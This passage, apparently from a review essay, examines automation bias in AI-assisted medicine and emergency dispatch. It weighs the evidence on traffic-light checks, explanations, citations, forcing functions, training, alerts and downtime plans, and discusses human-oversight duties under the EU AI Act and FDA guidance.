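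The nudge may also have helped on the sound recommendations, by encouraging physicians to accept them. The average gain would be the same if physicians improved by about 15 points on the flawed cases and none on the sound ones, or by 5 on the flawed cases and 10 on the sound ones. In the second scenario, the nudge would mostly be reducing under-reliance.

The traffic light works only if the checking models flag wrong advice. Suppose each of the three models misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of errors. If they always miss the same ones, all three will miss 20%, which is 25 times as many. Models trained on similar text probably fall in between. When all three miss an error, the physician may see a green light beside a wrong recommendation, and could be more likely to accept it than if there were no light.

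The trial probably overstates how well the traffic light works in this respect. GPT-5.1 gave the advice and was also one of the checkers, but the researchers added the errors. Nothing in particular would make GPT-5.1 agree with those errors, whereas it may well be confident in errors of its own.

Other evidence on confidence signals is mixed. The Swedish dispatchers followed the model about as often when its mark signalled low confidence as when it signalled high. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found only two that tested showing the software's certainty. In one, clinicians diagnosed better overall when they saw it, but worse when the software was highly certain.

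### Explanations and citations

An AI's explanation should let a clinician reject advice that rests on a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with image-based ones.

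The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from systematically biased models, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have recovered some of the loss or none of it.

The review of 45 studies found similarly mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that people did worse than with AI that gave no explanations. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

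The inconsistency may be partly due to how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Highlighting the area of a chest X-ray that influenced the prediction does not meet this condition, because the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, which was the original task.

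Written arguments can be easier to check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the US law school admission test, where everything needed to judge an argument is on the page. They were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5% of the time with only its prediction. The model alone scored 60%. Even so, people with explanations recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong predictions.

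In medicine, citations offer something similar, because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language model that retrieves medical texts and cites them. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

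What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

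Chanda and colleagues consider the result in the bottom row a safety risk, because a citation that seems to support a wrong answer may lead a doctor to abandon a right one. But the result is an association and comes from only 48 decisions. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, and physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

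By the same counts, trusting a supportive citation was usually sensible. In the 144 decisions where a citation seemed supportive and only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 121 times. Physicians would have got 121 right answers by always switching to CORA's answer, but they got 101. Across all the decisions, they rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA 17 times. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it.

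Making the citations less persuasive would therefore probably have led to fewer right answers overall, at least on these exam-style questions. A better remedy would be to check that a source supports the answer before the software displays it, though this would not help when the source itself is wrong or out of date.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Doctors used these before AI, for example by pausing to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

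Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The researchers analysed the three forcing designs as one group, and a later comparison found no significant differences among them:

| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
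|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong AI advice but did not improve accuracy overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same tradeoff, in which people accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones.

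On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy to prevent a few dangerous mistakes. Still, forcing seems to become harder to justify as tools improve.

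People also tended to like the more effective designs less, and those who preferred and trusted a design more did worse when its advice was wrong. The average ratings were close, however, at 3.8 out of 5 for immediate suggestions and 3.6 for forcing designs. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing designs, so these designs may least help the people most inclined to accept advice without thinking.

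The clinical tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 among 70 US physicians. One group saw the AI's assessment first. The other group answered first, and the AI then pointed out where its answers agreed and disagreed with theirs.

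Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, those who answered first averaged 82%, and those without AI averaged 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90%, so the trial mainly measured how much answering first lowers scores when the advice is good. It could not show much about how well physicians resist bad advice.

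Cases took 57 seconds longer when physicians answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour a day for a doctor who consulted the AI about 20 patients. Transcripts also suggested that the AI's analysis was influenced by the physician's answers, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. A tool that asks for the doctor's opinion first may therefore need to withhold that opinion from the model until the model has answered.

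In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 German-speaking physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer.

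Having participants decide before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the last block, those who decided first were right 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it immediately. Over the experiment, participants who decided first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers did not become less accurate. They often had the right answer at first and then changed it.

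The researchers had told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and they suggest this may have led participants to doubt themselves before doubting the AI. The stated accuracy in the nudge trial was meant to have the opposite effect. People can take a benchmark figure as a warning that a tool makes mistakes or as reassurance that it rarely does, and the figure does not show whether the tool has broken since it was tested.

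Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill. In the experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the scenario looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. Deciding first would therefore improve patients' trust even if it did not improve diagnoses.

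### Training and practice without AI

Training in the use of AI has not removed automation bias. The physicians in the earlier trial with planted errors had completed a course, and those in the nudge trial had to have at least 10 hours of training. Neither trial had an untrained comparison group. The review of 45 studies found very little on training. Teaching people about AI did not change their trust in it, and in the studies that examined knowledge of AI, that knowledge either had no effect on decisions or made them worse.

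Training can still teach facts about a particular tool that general warnings leave out, such as which patients it works poorly for and what its alerts omit. For example, a nurse who knows that a score doesn't account for drugs that slow the pulse has a reason to doubt a low score for a patient taking one of them.

AI can also help staff practise the underlying work. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in Nashville's emergency communications department in which language models play callers. Trainees speak to them over ordinary telephone equipment. The system then reports which protocol steps the trainee completed or missed, and quality assurance staff check the report against the recording.

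To make the reports reliable, the researchers translated 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules and used language models only for narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker had asked for the address. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the best method that used only a language model.

In six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. The recordings total 5,244 minutes, or about 28 minutes per person, while a new call-taker can need up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction. These figures show that a busy centre will use such a system, but not that trainees handle real calls better afterwards.

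Trainees also sometimes reported a system error when they had made the mistake themselves. One thought that asking for the address was the same as verifying it. If staff treat correct feedback as a malfunction, they will learn less from it, and a developer who accepts every complaint may break a system that works.

Simulated cases of this kind could also preserve unaided skill. Bainbridge proposed in 1983 that operators should run a process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The fall in detection after Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI has renewed interest in such practice, but nobody has established how often an endoscopist or radiologist needs to work without AI, or whether short periods are enough.

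Working without a good AI tool can harm real patients. For example, if AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma from 28% to 34%, and the doctor switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, about six patients will leave with adenomas the doctor would have found with it. Practice on stored videos with known answers avoids this harm but takes time away from patients.

### Fewer and better-timed alerts

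Designers can reduce alert fatigue by raising the threshold, muting repeat alerts or showing alerts only when someone can act on them. Most of the evidence on muting AI alerts comes from simulations that use stored scores. In simulations with Epic's sepsis model, muting did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Simulations with stored scores cannot show whether nurses who receive fewer alerts respond to a larger share of them.

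The two ambulance trials suggest that timing matters, since dispatchers largely disregarded the unrequested alerts in Copenhagen but often followed the advice they had asked for in Sweden. But the tasks differed in other ways, including how often the advice was right, so the comparison can't prove that timing made the difference.

The best evidence for making alarms easier to interpret, rather than reducing their number, comes from a wearable aid for nurses. Nurses responded faster with the aid in a small simulation, but the simulation could not show whether the improvement would last.

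### Checks, handovers and downtime

A team can also protect itself with a rota that names one person for each software check. This takes little effort and would address the confusion over roles that the radiotherapy analysis found.

A second reviewer helps less if they rely on the first. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a physician described a system in which an assistant and a senior physician both review findings, and saw it as protection against relying entirely on AI. If each would notice 60% of the AI's errors alone and they work independently, together they would notice 84%. If the senior physician instead assumes the assistant has checked and notices only 20%, together they would notice 68%, not much more than one careful person. Hiding the AI's output from one of them until that person has judged the case would help keep them independent.

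A handover rule could require staff to say which conclusions came from software and which from examining the patient. For example, "The score is 55 and I have not examined her since four" gives the next nurse much more information than "she is at moderate risk". The rule would take a few seconds per patient and is a reasonable response to the way errors pass between colleagues, but trials of such rules for AI output are lacking.

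Plans for downtime have to cover silent failures, such as Copenhagen's overloaded servers and the intensive care unit's lost monitoring data, as well as obvious ones. A ward that uses an early-warning system therefore needs a signal that the software is running, a named person who decides when to stop relying on it, and enough nurses to return to manual observations. If a ward has 28 patients who need observations every four hours, and each set takes five minutes, the manual work takes 35 minutes of nursing time an hour. Managers may have assigned that time to other tasks since the ward began using the software.

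SAPEA's review accompanies expert recommendations for the European Union's crisis coordination centre, which had asked for advice. The recommendations include training staff to use both AI and non-AI tools, carrying out a formal technical assessment of the risks, and considering how else authorities could use the money and effort that an AI tool would take. No experiment has shown how much these measures help.

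In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, only six of 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked about changes. Organisers of a crisis exercise could therefore let a flood forecast or damage map become gradually less accurate, then record when each agency notices and whether it warns the others. This would be a harder test than announcing that the AI has failed, which tests only whether staff can manage without it.

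### Legal duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developers and users of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

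Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals and ambulance services, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency call classification, and until August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

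Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, judging by how physicians with AI training performed. The requirements for authority and support are more useful because a hospital can't meet them just by adding a checkbox for nurses, but neither article sets a minimum time for checking or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration takes the view that clinicians cannot do this when a decision is urgent, so software for such decisions is still regulated as a device. The revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on it if only one recommendation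 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge them. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. Clinicians need the reasons to check a recommendation properly, but having access to them does not show that the check works.

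### Protection or blame

Schlicker and colleagues' experiment offers some support for human oversight. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, yet participants were right 58% of the time. A doctor on a ward might have caught more of the errors, because they would also have the patient's history, symptoms and other tests.

The argument against human review is that reviewers also add errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how doctors dismiss correct advice that contradicts their first impression and accept wrong advice that confirms it. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right on 90% of recordings and participants using it on 81%. Review therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two conditions, review would improve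 average accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time.

That calculation is too pessimistic about doctors in ordinary practice, and more than a third of the participants were students. But the calculation does show that reviewing each case is an inefficient way to detect a broken tool. Schlicker and colleagues propose sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients. Suppose a department compares 20 of the AI's outputs with confirmed diagnoses each week and investigates if five or more are wrong. If the tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the department would have about a 95% chance of noticing in the first week. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the department would raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks.

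Clinicians would still have to judge individual patients, which monitoring cannot do. Whether people can check the software's advice in time depends on the task. A doctor can look up a suspicious drug dose in a minute, but a dispatcher cannot recalculate a risk score with a caller on the line, and a planner cannot survey a flooded district to test a damage map. Holding these people legally responsible for errors they could not have found gives the organisations that chose the tool less reason to look for those errors. If regulators accept a signature as proof of oversight, Article 26 will mainly determine who is blamed. It can protect patients if regulators instead ask hospitals to show that their overseers have the time and information to overrule the software.
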